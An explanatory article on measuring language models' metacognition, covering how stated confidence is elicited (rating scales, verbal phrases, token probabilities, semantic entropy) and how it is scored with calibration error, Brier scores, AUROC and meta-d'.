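# Measuring machine metacognition: when a model's stated uncertainty predicts its failures and improves its decisions

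## What it means for a model to know that it may be wrong

Metacognition is the ability to keep track of how well one's own thinking is going and to act on the result. A student uses it when she skips an exam question she cannot answer and comes back to it at the end. Psychologists have measured it in people since at least the 1960s and in animals since the 1990s. Since about 2022, computer scientists have looked for something similar in large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. They do this mostly because the models' mistakes read as fluently as their correct answers, and people who rely on the models would like to know which answers to check.

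The obvious thing to do is ask the model how sure it is. It will reply, and the reply may be worthless.

Suppose two models answer the same 100 questions. Each gets 70 right and 30 wrong, and each writes "I am not sure" next to 30 of its answers. Model A puts 24 of those hedges on wrong answers and 6 on right ones. Model B places its hedges at random, so about 9 land on wrong answers and 21 on right ones. Model A's answers are wrong 80% of the time when it hedges and about 9% of the time when it doesn't, while Model B's are wrong about 30% of the time either way. Because both models hedge in the same words, a single conversation isn't enough to tell them apart.

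### Three tests

A hedge must pass three separate tests to be worth having. The prediction test is whether the model fails more often when it hedges. The control test is whether the model's uncertainty changes what it does, such as making it withhold the answer or look something up. The benefit test is whether those changes improve the results.

Model A passes the prediction test, but it may still fail the control test if it writes "I am not sure" and always answers anyway. If a right answer earns one point, a wrong answer loses one, and a withheld answer scores zero, A gets 70 − 30 = 40 points by answering everything. If it withheld the 30 answers it hedged on, it would keep 64 right answers and 6 wrong ones, for 58 points, which is 18 more.

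If Model B follows the same rule and withholds every answer it hedges on, its behaviour changes, but its score falls from 40 to 28 because it loses 21 right answers to avoid 9 wrong ones.

Even good hedges can fail the benefit test when a model uses them to decide which answers to withhold. Suppose every withheld answer loses 0.8 points because a customer goes unserved. Model A's score then falls from 58 points to 34, and it would have done better to answer everything. Its hedged answers would lose 18 points over 30 questions, or 0.6 each, so withholding them helps only if the penalty is below 0.6. A's hedges track its errors exactly as well as before; only the penalty has changed. *Language models seek help despite guaranteed score losses in question answering* (2026) reports something similar in real models, which asked for help even where asking was certain to lower their score.

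### Monitoring and control

The standard vocabulary for metacognition comes from research on human memory. Nelson and Narens (1990), in *Metamemory*, split a thinking system into two levels. The object-level does the work, such as learning a list of words, and the meta-level holds a running model of how that work is going. Monitoring is the flow of information from the object-level to the meta-level, and control is the flow in the other direction, which starts, continues or stops a piece of work. They compare monitoring to listening through a telephone handset and control to speaking into it.

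Control is logically independent of monitoring, just as speaking into a telephone gives you no information about the other end. Nelson and Narens also describe systems that have only one of the two. One kind issues commands but gets no feedback. Another, which they call "spylike", has all the information but no power to act. Model A is spylike when it hedges and answers anyway, and Model B is the first kind when it withholds answers at random.

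The textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) finds some evidence that language models monitor their own uncertainty, but less that they control their behaviour in response, since they often fail to use the signals they have. The opposite failure, in which the monitoring itself is poor, also occurs. *Language Models Steer on Injected Uncertainty Tokens, but Fail to Self-Monitor* (Theron, 2026) gives a clear example. Four openly available models solved mathematics problems step by step and wrote down a percentage confidence after each step. Their monitoring was close to useless, because average confidence at the first wrong step was still between 95% and 99.9%, depending on the model.

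Theron then overwrote the number. When the text at the wrong step read 10% instead of 95%, the models went on to fix the problem 3.7 to 22.5 percentage points more often. But a low number planted after a correct step made them abandon sound reasoning, and cut the share of problems they solved by up to 22.8 points. This result usefully separates the ability to act on doubt from the ability to express it at the right step. Because Theron changed only the number and kept the preceding text the same, the experiment also shows that the number caused the change in behavior, which a correlation between hedging and caution would not show. These are small models, of 7 to 15 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), so the percentages shouldn't be assumed to hold for the strongest current systems.

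Nelson and Narens wanted psychologists to treat introspective reports as data to be explained, rather than accept them as true. They compared introspection to a telescope, which an early astronomer simply trusted but someone who studies optics examines to find out where it is accurate and where it distorts. An experiment they describe shows that self-reports can be wrong. College students studied each item for as long as they liked, with instructions to continue until they were sure of recalling it perfectly, but they recalled only 49% on the test.

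Psychologists have a second pair of terms for the gap between those students' certainty and their scores. Type 1 performance is performance on the task itself, and Type 2 performance is how well one judges, answer by answer, whether one got it right. Models A and B have the same Type 1 performance, 70 out of 100, and differ only in Type 2. It is possible to do well on either type and badly on the other. An expert who gets 95 of 100 questions right but feels equally sure about all of them has no Type 2 ability on that exam. A novice who gets half of them wrong has perfect Type 2 performance if he can tell exactly which answers are wrong.

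A model can be perfectly calibrated, meaning that its confidence exactly matches its accuracy, and still give no indication of which answers are wrong. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (Yona, Geva and Matias, 2026) gives the example of a system that attaches 60% confidence to every answer and is right 60% of the time. Its confidence is the same for right and wrong answers. Formal scores for Type 2 performance are designed to detect this problem.

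### Confidence without words

Animals can't report a percentage, so comparative psychologists had to study their confidence through choices alone. J. D. Smith and colleagues published the first such experiment, with a dolphin, in 1995. *Multiple demonstrations of metacognition in nonhumans* (Hampton, 2009) describes it in detail. The dolphin had to press the left paddle if it heard a tone at 2100 hertz, and the right paddle if the tone was anywhere from 1200 to 2099 hertz. Low tones were easy and tones just under 2100 were hard. Once the dolphin had learned the task, the experimenters added a third paddle, which let it decline the trial and take an easy one instead. It rarely pressed the third paddle after low tones, and pressed it more often as the tones approached 2100.

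A later experiment with rats, described by Crystal (2019), makes the logic easier to see because the rewards are explicit. The rats had to classify a duration by pressing a lever, earning 6 food pellets if they were right and nothing if they were wrong. A rat could also decline the test beforehand and get 3 pellets for certain. If its chance of being right is *p*, taking the test is worth 6*p* pellets on average, so it should take the test when *p* is above one half and decline when *p* is below. The rat's choice shows whether it is acting as if *p* is above or below one half, even though it never reports *p*.

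On some trials the experimenters removed the option to decline. The rats declined more often as the task got harder, and on hard trials they did worse when forced to take the test than when they had chosen to take it. A rat that declined at random would do equally well on forced and chosen tests, so the trials these rats declined were disproportionately ones they would have got wrong.

Hampton reduced the method to a few requirements. The subject must have a main behaviour that the experimenter can score for accuracy, and the accuracy must vary. The subject must also have a separate behaviour, such as declining, and the experimenter must check whether it correlates with accuracy. These requirements don't involve language or feelings, so the method applies to anything that can decline a question, including a computer program. Ackerman (2025), in *Evidence for Limited Metacognition in LLMs*,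 applied the idea to language models by letting them either answer a question or pass it to a teammate.

Language models do little except produce language, but the way they produce it is the reason to study them with a method designed for animals that cannot speak.

### How a model comes to write "I am not sure"

A language model writes one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. At each step, the model uses the text so far to compute a probability for every token in its vocabulary, and the software picks one and adds it to the text. After "The capital of Australia is", a model might give "Canberra" a probability of 0.92 and "Sydney" 0.05. If the company running the model releases these token probabilities, researchers can compute a measure of confidence from them without asking the model how confident it is.

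A token probability applies to a particular wording, not to the claim itself, and the same claim can be worded in many ways. Lin, Hilton and Evans (2022) pointed out in *Teaching Models to Express Their Uncertainty in Words* that each paraphrase may therefore get a low probability even when there is no doubt about the claim. Multiple-choice questions mostly avoid this problem because the answer is a single letter.

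A model produces the words "I am not sure" by the same process as it produces an answer such as "Canberra". It has learned from human writing where people tend to put those words, and it can put them in similar places without estimating its own chance of being right. Ackerman calls language models "almost preternaturally ill-suited to trustworthy self reports" because they have absorbed so much introspective prose that they can produce more of it to fit any occasion. Companies then train the models further on people's ratings of their replies, which also shapes how the models talk rather than how well they judge their own chances. Steyvers and Peters (2025), in *Metacognition and Uncertainty Communication in Humans and Large Language Models*, suggest that this training pushes models to hedge too little, because raters prefer replies without hedges.

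A model that copies its hedges from people is also likely to hedge in the wrong places. GPT-3, the OpenAI model that Lin and colleagues used, beat most humans on a computer security quiz but was much worse than humans at arithmetic problems like 2 × 3 × 7. If it hedged where a person would, it would express doubt about the security questions and confidence about the arithmetic.

A hedge can still carry information even if it is a learned phrase, provided the model is more likely to write it when something inside the model that correlates with being wrong increases. We can test this by counting errors, as with Models A and B.

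### The first experiments, in 2022

*Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues, 2022), one of two 2022 papers that are the usual starting points, tested models of up to 52 billion parameters at Anthropic. The researchers had a model answer a question, then showed it the answer and asked whether it was true. They used the probability the model gave to "True" as its confidence, called P(True). They also trained models to predict from the question alone whether they would answer correctly, and called this probability P(IK), for "I know". Both measures separated right answers from wrong ones fairly well, and larger models did better. P(IK) generalized only partly to new kinds of task, where its probabilities were often inaccurate.

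Lin and colleagues trained GPT-3 to write a confidence, such as "61%", after its answers to addition and subtraction problems, then tested it on other arithmetic. On questions with several correct answers, its stated confidence had a mean squared error of 22.0 (lower is better), compared with 34.1 for a constant guess. On multiplication and division, it did no better than a constant guess, with an error of 15.5 compared with 15.3. The training labels were crude because each was GPT-3's average accuracy on that type of problem. An easy problem like 10 × 10 could get a low confidence because most two-digit multiplications were hard.

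These experiments are relevant to the prediction test. Kadavath and colleagues showed that accuracy rose when they kept only the answers with P(True) above one half, but the researchers discarded the other answers, not the model.

### What a functional definition leaves out

In *Metacognition in LLMs*, Liu, Gani and colleagues (2026) reviewed the literature and found the word "metacognition" used for anything from confidence scores to a model revising its own output. The stricter term "functional metacognition" means a system's capacity to assess its own performance and use that assessment, with behaviour as the only evidence.

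That definition does not cover experience, and Van Duijn and colleagues note that a system could in principle meet it without being conscious. Animal researchers have faced the same issue for decades. Subias, Katsu and Yamada (2024), in *Metacognition in nonhuman primates*, distinguish being in a state from knowing that one is in it. A monkey may be uncertain, and react sensibly, without representing to itself that it is uncertain. Philosophers disagree about whether metacognition requires such a representation, and counting a model's hedges and errors cannot settle the question. Some, as Proust (2025) explains in *Metacognition*, require it, while others accept a feeling of uncertainty that guides behaviour.

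The definition also doesn't specify where the confidence comes from. The dolphin may have learned simply that tones near 2100 hertz are poorly rewarded, which is a fact about the tones, not about itself. *Fine-Tuning Language Models to Know What They Know* (2026) makes a similar point about models, that lower confidence on questions that look difficult can make a system more reliable without any self-knowledge. This may not matter to someone who only wants to know which answers to check, until the questions change. A model that has learned to doubt long questions will still be confident on a short one that it cannot answer. Kadavath and colleagues noted in a 2022 footnote that a model trained to predict whether it knows the answer could be learning how hard the question is in general.

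## Ways of getting a model to state its uncertainty

Researchers need a statement of confidence with every answer to test whether a model's uncertainty predicts its errors, but models seldom include one unless prompted. There are several methods of getting one, and the same model's stated confidence can be worthless under one method and fairly informative under another.

### A number from 0 to 100

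The usual method is to add a line to the prompt asking for a confidence from 0 to 100, and models usually answer 90, 95 or 100.

Dai and Wang (2026), in *Beyond 0–100*, studied how much the rating scale affects the confidence a model states. They put about 3,100 questions on general knowledge, school mathematics and popular misconceptions to six models: GPT-5.2 from OpenAI, Gemini 3.1 Pro from Google, two Llama 4 models from Meta and two Qwen3 models from Alibaba. For each question, they asked the model to answer and then give its confidence as a whole number, explaining that the bottom of the scale meant no confidence and the top meant certainty.

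On the 0–100 scale, each model's three most common numbers made up between 78% and 92% of its replies, and no model used more than 28 of the 101 possible numbers. Gemini wrote 100 for 68% of the questions and was right on only 79% of those. GPT-5.2's most common number was 95, which it wrote for 42% of the questions, and it was right on 85% of those.

This looks more like a habit of writing round numbers than an estimate, and tests with unusual scales support that interpretation. When Dai and Wang asked for a number from 3 to 38, multiples of five still made up at least 58% of every model's replies, although only 7 of the 36 permitted numbers are multiples of five. One Qwen3 model went outside the range in 21% of its replies. Raising the bottom of the scale from 0 to 60 made the replies bunch more tightly near the top and separate right answers from wrong ones less well.

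Dai and Wang also compared confidence scales of 0–5, 0–10, 0–20, 0–50 and 0–100, adding a seventh, smaller model. Their main score is a ratio meant to measure how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones, adjusted for task difficulty, with 1 as the ideal. The 0–20 scale scored best for all seven models, and 0–5 scored worst. Switching from the standard scale to 0–20 raised GPT-5.2's score from 0.92 to 0.95 and Llama 4 Maverick's from 0.82 to 0.89.

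It's not clear that the 0–20 scale is better, though. Dai and Wang computed the score by splitting replies into high and low confidence at fixed points, 90% and 95% of the way up each scale. On a 0–100 scale, "above 90%" includes ten numbers, among them the popular 95, but on a 0–10 scale it includes only 10. Some of the difference between scales may therefore come from where the cutoff falls. They also calculated the score's adjustment for difficulty from the confidence ratings, though it is normally calculated from performance on the task.

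The evidence that the 0–20 scale improves calibration is weaker still. When Dai and Wang sorted GPT-5.2's general-knowledge replies into confidence bands of equal width, the average gap between its confidence and its accuracy fell from 0.082 on the standard scale to 0.054 on the 0–20 scale. When they put equal numbers of replies in each band, the gap fell only from 0.051 to 0.048. The bunching of replies is better supported, and it is reason enough to look at the raw replies before calculating anything from them.

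### Words instead of numbers

A researcher can instead offer the model an ordered list of phrases. One method in *The Zero-Step Thinking* (2025) uses ten, from "Almost no chance" (0 to 0.1) to "Almost certain" (0.9 to 1), and the software records the lower end of the range the model picks. A model that always picks "Almost certain" is therefore recorded as 0.9 confident, and no model can be recorded as 1. The phrases remove the tendency to choose round numbers, but a model can still write "Almost certain" as habitually as it writes 95.

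A yes/no question is cruder, because a model can give the same "yes" whether its chance of success is 51% or 99%. A model that answers yes whenever its chances exceed 30% also looks more confident than one that does so only above 80%, even if both rank the questions in the same order. Moran and Whiting (2026), in *LLMs Show No Signs Of Individuated Metacognition*, asked 20 models whether they could answer questions from six test sets. They chose yes/no partly because models from different companies may use a graded scale differently. Asking many times and taking the share of yeses recovers some of the lost detail, and Moran and Whiting did this with one or two models per test set, asking each question 20 times.

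Even then, the verdict left out information that was in the model's own text. Moran and Whiting built a simple classifier from surface features of the question and of the reasoning before the verdict, such as how often "maybe", "wait" and "stuck" appeared. On three of the six test sets, it predicted success better than the share of yeses did. They measured both by AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen right answer gets a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. On legal questions, the classifier reached 0.79 and the share of yeses 0.47. The comparison slightly favors the classifier, which was trained on examples already marked right or wrong and reached 0.66 on the legal questions from the question alone.

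The most natural method is to look for hedges in the model's ordinary answer, such as "It is likely that" or "I think, but I'm not certain". Someone then has to turn the hedges into numbers. Steyvers and Peters report that recent models translate between phrases and probabilities much as people do on average, so another model can do this tolerably well. An answer with no hedge is harder to interpret, because the model may be fully confident or may have left out its uncertainty. In a long answer, it can also be unclear whether "probably" applies to the main claim or to some detail.

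### Reading the probabilities directly

Researchers can compute log-probability confidence from the token probabilities of a model's answer, without asking the model how confident it is. According to Steyvers and Peters, studies consistently find that such measures separate right answers from wrong ones better than stated confidence does.

Reading uncertainty from the probability of the answer token works badly with reasoning models, which write out a long chain of working before they reply. If that working ends with "so the answer must be B", the next token will almost certainly be "B", whether or not the working is sound. Any uncertainty was in the earlier steps. Moran and Whiting note that recovering it would require sampling the whole chain several times, and that some companies don't release full token probabilities.

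P(True), the probability a model gives to "True" when asked whether its own answer is true, largely avoids the problem of paraphrases, because every wording of a correct answer should get the same one-word verdict. It still needs token probabilities, and a reasoning model that has already concluded "True" in its reasoning will again give that word a probability near 1. The model is also checking its own work, so a misconception that led to a wrong answer may well lead it to answer "True" as well.

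### Agreement among repeated answers

If the model's software picks tokens with some randomness, the model can give different answers to the same question. The share of repeated tries that give the same answer is a measure of confidence, and it doesn't require token probabilities or asking the model how confident it is. The measure is coarse when there are few tries. For example, a method tested in *The Zero-Step Thinking* could only produce scores of 33%, 67% or 100%.

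A larger difficulty is deciding what counts as agreement, since "Paris" and "It's Paris" are different strings with the same meaning. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, solved this by grouping answers by meaning. Two answers go in the same group if each entails the other, and a language model or a specialised program judges whether it does. The semantic entropy is then

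*H* = −Σ *p*(*c*) log₂ *p*(*c*)

where the sum runs over the groups and *p*(*c*) is the share of answers in group *c*. (The original version weights answers by their token probabilities instead of counting them, and works about equally well.) *H* is zero when every answer means the same thing and grows as the meanings scatter.

Suppose we ask a model for the capital of France ten times, and it answers "Paris" four times, "It's Paris" three times, "France's capital Paris" twice and "Lyon" once. If we count each wording separately, the shares are 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, and the entropy is 1.85 bits, which suggests a good deal of doubt. If we group the answers by meaning, the shares are 0.9 and 0.1, and the entropy is only 0.47 bits. Ten answers spread evenly over five different cities would give 2.32 bits.

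Farquhar and colleagues tested semantic entropy on 30 combinations of task and model, with ten tries per question. Its average AUROC was 0.79, compared with 0.69 for entropy without the grouping and 0.70 for a version of P(True). The models had at most 70 billion parameters and were well behind current ones. P(True) improved with model size, so the gap may have narrowed since.

The grouping can go wrong. A model asked when the broadcaster BSkyB launched its digital service sometimes gave the full date, 1 October 1998, and sometimes only the year. The program put these in different groups and flagged the answer as unreliable, though most people would call both versions correct.

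Longer texts need extra steps, because two biographies of the same person may differ only in which facts they mention. Farquhar and colleagues had a model split each biography into individual claims and write questions that each claim would answer. They then sampled new answers to those questions and measured the entropy of the answers together with the original claim. This multiplies the computation required, and even a short factual question takes ten answers instead of one.

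### Before the attempt and after it

Any method that asks a model for a judgement can ask before or after the model attempts the question, and the two judgements are about different things. *CALIBER* (Finlay, Kurien and colleagues, 2026) writes the first as *P*(correct | question) and the second as *P*(correct | question, reasoning, answer). Suppose a model gets a certain problem right on 6 tries out of 10. The ideal judgement is 60% before each try, but afterwards it is 100% for the six correct answers and 0% for the four wrong ones. A model that says 60% after a wrong answer has correctly estimated its chance of success on the problem, but not the chance that this particular answer is correct.

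*Beyond Calibration* (Kale, 2026) compared the confidence that GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 stated before and after answering a question. The first prompt showed only the question, told the model "Do not solve it at all", and asked for its likelihood of success from 0 to 100%. The model then answered in a separate step. A final prompt showed it the question and its answer and asked how likely the answer was to be correct. The table gives the AUROC for each judgement.

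| Model | Questions | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | Trivia | 0.57 | 0.61 |
| GPT-5.4 | Mathematics | 0.72 | 0.75 |
| GPT-5.4 | Logic puzzles | 0.68 | 0.69 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Trivia | 0.66 | 0.70 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Mathematics | 0.50 | 0.79 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Logic puzzles | 0.77 | 0.70 |

Models usually judge their answers better after answering than before, but most of the differences are small enough to be noise, since the margins of error are around 0.05 or more. The clear exception is Claude on mathematics, where its judgements were no better than chance before answering and quite good afterwards. On logic puzzles, Claude's calibration got clearly worse after it answered, with the average gap between confidence and accuracy rising from 0.34 to 0.47. GPT-5.4's gap on the same puzzles fell from 0.48 to 0.29.

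Kale's larger comparison, *Future Confidence Distillation in Large Language Models* (2026), added five open models and covered nine sets of questions. Its results followed much the same pattern. Judging afterwards helped most on mathematics, but on logic GPT-5.4 and Claude separated right from wrong answers better when they judged beforehand. Judging afterwards took 2.3 to 2.5 times as much computation, because the model had to produce the answer first. Judging beforehand is attractive mainly because it could save that computation, for example by sending a hard question straight to a stronger model.

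### Solving the problem to find out

This saving may disappear with a reasoning model, which is trained to work through problems in writing before it replies. A question about whether the model could solve a problem includes the whole problem, and the most reliable way to find out is to solve it. Nothing in the mechanism separates text that estimates the chance of success from text that works out the answer, so the model may attempt the problem before giving its "beforehand" judgement.

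Moran and Whiting found that reasoning models tried to solve mathematics problems when asked only whether they could. They flagged a reply as an attempt if it had at least three of five features: phrases such as "therefore", mathematical notation, words for calculation, numbered steps, and a length of more than 120 words. The cut-off is rough, but they checked it by reading a sample of replies. Differences in confidence between two models helped predict which would do better on a particular problem, but only when one was a reasoning model and the other wasn't, because the reasoning model's advantage came from having tried the problem.

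A model told not to solve a problem may still reason about it. In *Thinking Inertia*, Lei, Lin and colleagues (2026) switched off DeepSeek-V4-Flash's reasoning mode, but it still wrote out some reasoning in 99.9% of its replies to open-ended questions. Across five models, a strict instruction to give only the answer raised compliance from almost none to about 40% of replies, but lowered accuracy by about 15 percentage points. The study asked for answers rather than confidence, and the models wrote out much less reasoning when the reply was a plain yes or no. They might therefore comply more often when asked for a single confidence number, but researchers would have to check.

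A hard limit on the length of the answer is more dependable. In the larger of Kale's studies, the open models had only 32 tokens to state their confidence, which left little room for reasoning.

Even this doesn't guarantee that the judgement comes before the answer. *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) describes a forecasting model that had to answer immediately, with its reasoning left blank. On 67% of questions it gave the answer it most often reached after reasoning, and its stated confidence was also much the same. The model may therefore have something close to an answer for many questions before it writes anything.

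### Faithful or accurate

A statement of confidence is faithful if it matches the model's internal uncertainty, which researchers often estimate from the agreement among repeated answers, and accurate if it matches the chance that the answer is correct. Liu and colleagues point out that a faithful statement is inaccurate whenever the model's internal uncertainty is a poor guide to correctness.

Suppose a researcher asks a model 100 questions, ten times each, and the model gives the same answer to a question every time. Eighty of the answers are true and twenty are false, such as "Sydney is the capital of Australia." The semantic entropy is zero for all 100 questions, because each answer has an estimated probability of *p* = 1 and log 1 = 0. If the model writes "I am 100% sure" each time, its stated confidence is perfectly faithful to the consistency of its answers, even for the twenty that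 are false.

Suppose a model's answers show no sign of doubt, but only 80% of them are true. Writing "80%" next to every answer would fix its calibration but make it unfaithful, because the stated doubt would not match its answers. A model can also be unfaithful by overstating its certainty. If its answers about Australia's capital split evenly between Canberra and Sydney, and it writes "I am certain it is Canberra", the answer is right but the stated certainty is unfaithful.

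Taking more samples doesn't help with the Sydney answer. Farquhar and colleagues designed semantic entropy to catch wrong answers that change from one try to the next, and they say it misses errors a model has learned consistently from its training data. Showing the model its answer may not help either. In the smaller of his two studies, Kale found that models' confidence in hallucinated answers stayed high after the models had written them out.

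The two faults need different remedies. An unfaithful model has a signal of uncertainty that its words don't convey, and better reporting could fix that. Liu and colleagues conclude from several studies that leading models largely fail to convey this signal. A faithful model that is confidently wrong has no such signal to report, at least in its repeated answers.

Kale trained simple classifiers on the internal activations of five open models, meaning the numbers the models compute while processing text. The classifiers beat the models' stated confidence by 0.05 to 0.15 in AUROC. A model's stated confidence could therefore be faithful to the agreement among its answers and still leave out information in its activations, so anyone who claims that a model is faithful has to specify which measure of internal uncertainty they mean.

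## Scoring whether stated confidence separates right answers from wrong ones

Once a model has stated its confidence in each answer, a researcher can mark the answers and check whether the stated confidences were useful. Several scores summarise the result, and they can rank two models in opposite orders. Some measure calibration, and others measure discrimination, which is how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones.

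Suppose models C and D each answer ten questions and get eight right. Model C states 80% confidence in every answer. Model D states 95% confidence in its eight right answers and 60% in its two wrong ones. Someone who could check only two answers would prefer Model D, because its two least confident answers are the wrong ones. However, a score that computer scientists often report ranks Model C higher.

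### Calibration error and its bins

That score is the expected calibration error, or ECE. To calculate it, a researcher sorts the answers into bins by confidence (0–10%, 10–20% and so on) and finds the gap in each bin between the average confidence and the share of right answers. The ECE is the average gap, weighted by the number of answers in each bin:

ECE = Σ (*n*(*b*) / *N*) × |accuracy(*b*) − confidence(*b*)|

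Here *n*(*b*) is the number of answers in bin *b* and *N* is the total. All of Model C's answers fall in one bin, where confidence and accuracy are both 80%, so its ECE is 0. Model D has a gap of 0.05 on its eight right answers and 0.60 on its two wrong ones, so its ECE is 0.8 × 0.05 + 0.2 × 0.60 = 0.16.

The ECE depends on the bins, which the researcher chooses. With only two bins, 0–50% and 50–100%, all of Model D's answers would share a bin with an average confidence of 88% and an accuracy of 80%. Its ECE would fall from 0.16 to 0.08, because its underconfidence on right answers would cancel some of its overconfidence on wrong ones. Very narrow bins can inflate the ECE instead. If Model C had stated ten slightly different confidences around 80%, and each had its own bin, every right answer would show a gap of about 0.2 and every wrong one a gap of about 0.8. Model C's ECE would be about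 0.32, although it would be as well calibrated as before.

This problem is worse with language models because they state the same few round numbers, so moving a bin's edge can move a large share of the replies into a different bin. Dai and Wang found that the ECE of Llama 4 Maverick on general-knowledge questions was 0.115 with ten bins of equal width, 0.145 with twenty, and 0.078 with ten bins that each held the same number of replies. A difference of 0.03 between two models therefore means little unless it remains when the bins change. When a model uses only a handful of numbers, it's simpler to treat each number as its own bin and report how many answers each bin holds.

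### The Brier score

The Brier score avoids bins altogether. It is the average squared distance between the confidence and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one:

Brier = (1/*N*) × Σ (confidence − outcome)²

Lower scores are better. Model C scores (8 × 0.2² + 2 × 0.8²) / 10 = 0.16, and Model D scores (8 × 0.05² + 2 × 0.6²) / 10 = 0.074, so Model D now does better.

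This score is also hard to game. If an answer has probability *p* of being right and the model states confidence *q*, the expected score is *p*(1 − *q*)² + (1 − *p*)*q*², which is lowest when *q* = *p*. ECE is easier to game, because a model can get a perfect ECE by stating its average accuracy as its confidence in every answer.

If we group the answers by the number the model wrote, the Brier score splits into three parts:

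Brier = reliability − resolution + uncertainty

- Reliability is the average squared gap between confidence and accuracy in each group. It measures miscalibration, so despite its name, lower is better.
- Resolution is the average squared gap between each group's accuracy and the overall accuracy. It is high when different numbers go with different success rates.
- Uncertainty is accuracy × (1 − accuracy), and the confidence has no effect on it.

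Both models have an uncertainty of 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16. Model C's score is 0 − 0 + 0.16 = 0.16, and Model D's is 0.074 − 0.16 + 0.16 = 0.074. Model D's resolution is as high as it can be, so its entire score comes from miscalibration, which is easier to fix than low resolution. Replacing every 95% with 100% and every 60% with 0% would reduce Model D's Brier score to zero. No such replacement could improve Model C's score, because it gives all ten answers the same confidence. In practice, a researcher has to work out the replacements on one set of marked answers and test them on another.

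The Brier score mixes calibration with discrimination, so the less informative model can still get the better score. *Measuring (some aspects of) the metacognition of AI* (Servajean and Servajean, 2026) describes someone who gives 100% confidence to every right answer and 99% to every wrong one. With eight right answers and two wrong ones, this person's Brier score would be 0.196, worse than Model C's, even though the confidence ratings separate the right answers from the wrong ones.

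The uncertainty term makes Brier scores misleading when researchers compare tests of different difficulty. A model that is right 99% of the time and always states 99% confidence has a Brier score of about 0.01, far better than Model D's, even though it doesn't identify any of its errors. Researchers can correct for this by calculating 1 − Brier/uncertainty, which compares each model with a constant guess at its own accuracy. This gives 0 for Model C, 0 for the 99% model and 0.54 for Model D.

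### Ranking the answers

AUROC depends only on the order of the confidence values, not their size. It is the share of all possible pairs of one right answer and one wrong answer in which the right answer has the higher confidence, with ties counting as half. Model D has 8 × 2 = 16 such pairs, and the right answer has the higher confidence in all of them, so its AUROC is 1. Model C's 16 pairs are all ties, so its AUROC is 0.5.

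The same count works for hedges without numbers. Model A, from the 100-question example at the start, hedged on 24 of its 30 wrong answers and 6 of its 70 right ones. That makes 2,100 pairs of a wrong answer and a right one. Model A hedged on only the wrong answer in 1,536 pairs and only the right answer in 36, and the other 528 are ties. Its AUROC is (1,536 + 264) / 2,100 = 0.86.

AUROC stands for "area under the receiver operating characteristic". Fleming and Lau (2014) explain this curve in *How to measure metacognition*. For every confidence threshold, it plots the share of right answers above the threshold against the share of wrong answers above it, and the points are joined. The area under the curve equals the share of pairs of one right and one wrong answer in which the right answer has higher confidence, with ties counted as half.

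AUROC depends only on how confidence ranks the answers, so a model that gives 100% to every right answer and 99% to every wrong one gets a perfect score. A user who saw "99%" next to a wrong answer would still be misled. AUROC is the score to use when a program will sort answers by confidence and send the least confident ones for checking, but it doesn't show whether the stated percentages match how often the answers are right.

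The accuracy-coverage curve more closely reflects what happens when a model may withhold answers. Researchers rank the answers by confidence, keep only the most confident ones, and plot their accuracy against coverage, the share of answers kept. Model D is 100% accurate at every coverage up to 80%. Its accuracy falls to 89% when it keeps nine answers and to 80% when it keeps all ten. Model C stays at 80% on average at any coverage, because it has no basis for choosing which answers to keep. The height of the curve depends heavily on how many answers were right to begin with, so researchers often report the gain in accuracy at a fixed coverage as well. The curve alone doesn't determine how many answers to keep, because that depends on how harmful a mistake would be, which regret and decision value take into account.

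### Allowing for how hard the questions are

AUROC tends to rise when a task gets easier, even if the subject is no better at judging its own answers. Signal detection theory, the standard mathematical account of choices made on noisy evidence, explains why.

Suppose a model classifies film reviews as positive or negative. The theory treats the model's evidence about each review as a single number, which is higher on average for positive reviews. The model answers "positive" if the number is above a cut-off, and its confidence is the distance from the cut-off. When the reviews are hard to classify, nearly all the evidence is close to the cut-off, so right and wrong answers get similar confidence. With easy reviews, the evidence is far from the cut-off for most right answers but still close to it for wrong ones.

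The theory measures performance on the task itself by

*d*′ = *z*(hit rate) − *z*(false-alarm rate)

where the hit rate is the share of positive reviews that the model calls positive and the false-alarm rate is the share of negative reviews that it calls positive. The function *z* converts a share into standard deviations on a normal curve. A model with a hit rate of 84% and a false-alarm rate of 16% has a *d*′ of about 1 − (−1) = 2.

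An ideal observer, whose confidence uses all the evidence behind its answers, would get 69% of the reviews right with a *d*′ of 1, and its AUROC would be about 0.66. With a *d*′ of 2, it would get 84% right and its AUROC would be about 0.80. Two models with these AUROCs could therefore be equally good at judging their own answers and differ only in how well they read reviews.

Psychologists correct for this with meta-*d*′, the *d*′ that an ideal observer would need to produce the subject's confidence ratings. Suppose our model has a *d*′ of 2 but an AUROC of 0.66. An ideal observer with a *d*′ of 1 would have the same AUROC, so the model's meta-*d*′ is 1, and the ratio of meta-*d*′ to *d*′ is 0.5. Fleming and Lau interpret a ratio of 0.7 as a loss of 30% of the evidence between the decision and the confidence rating. The ratio can exceed 1 if the subject gets more information after answering.

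Servajean and Servajean applied the method to GPT-5, DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp and Mistral-Medium on three two-choice tasks: judging whether a sentence was positive or negative, whether it came from speech or writing, and whether it was missing a "the". The models also rated their confidence from 1 to 5. With 10,000 or 20,000 sentences per estimate, the ratios ran from about 0.65 to 0.90, so all three models lost some of the evidence when rating their confidence.

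By contrast, the AUROCs followed *d*′ closely, with a rank correlation of 0.9, where 1 means two orderings agree exactly and −1 means one is the reverse of the other. For GPT-5 and DeepSeek, AUROC changed significantly from task to task while the ratio did not. Mistral on speech and writing had a higher ratio but a lower AUROC than DeepSeek on positive and negative sentences. Servajean and Servajean picked that comparison, which changes both the model and the task, to show that the two scores can disagree. When they compared models on the same task, AUROC and the ratio mostly agreed.

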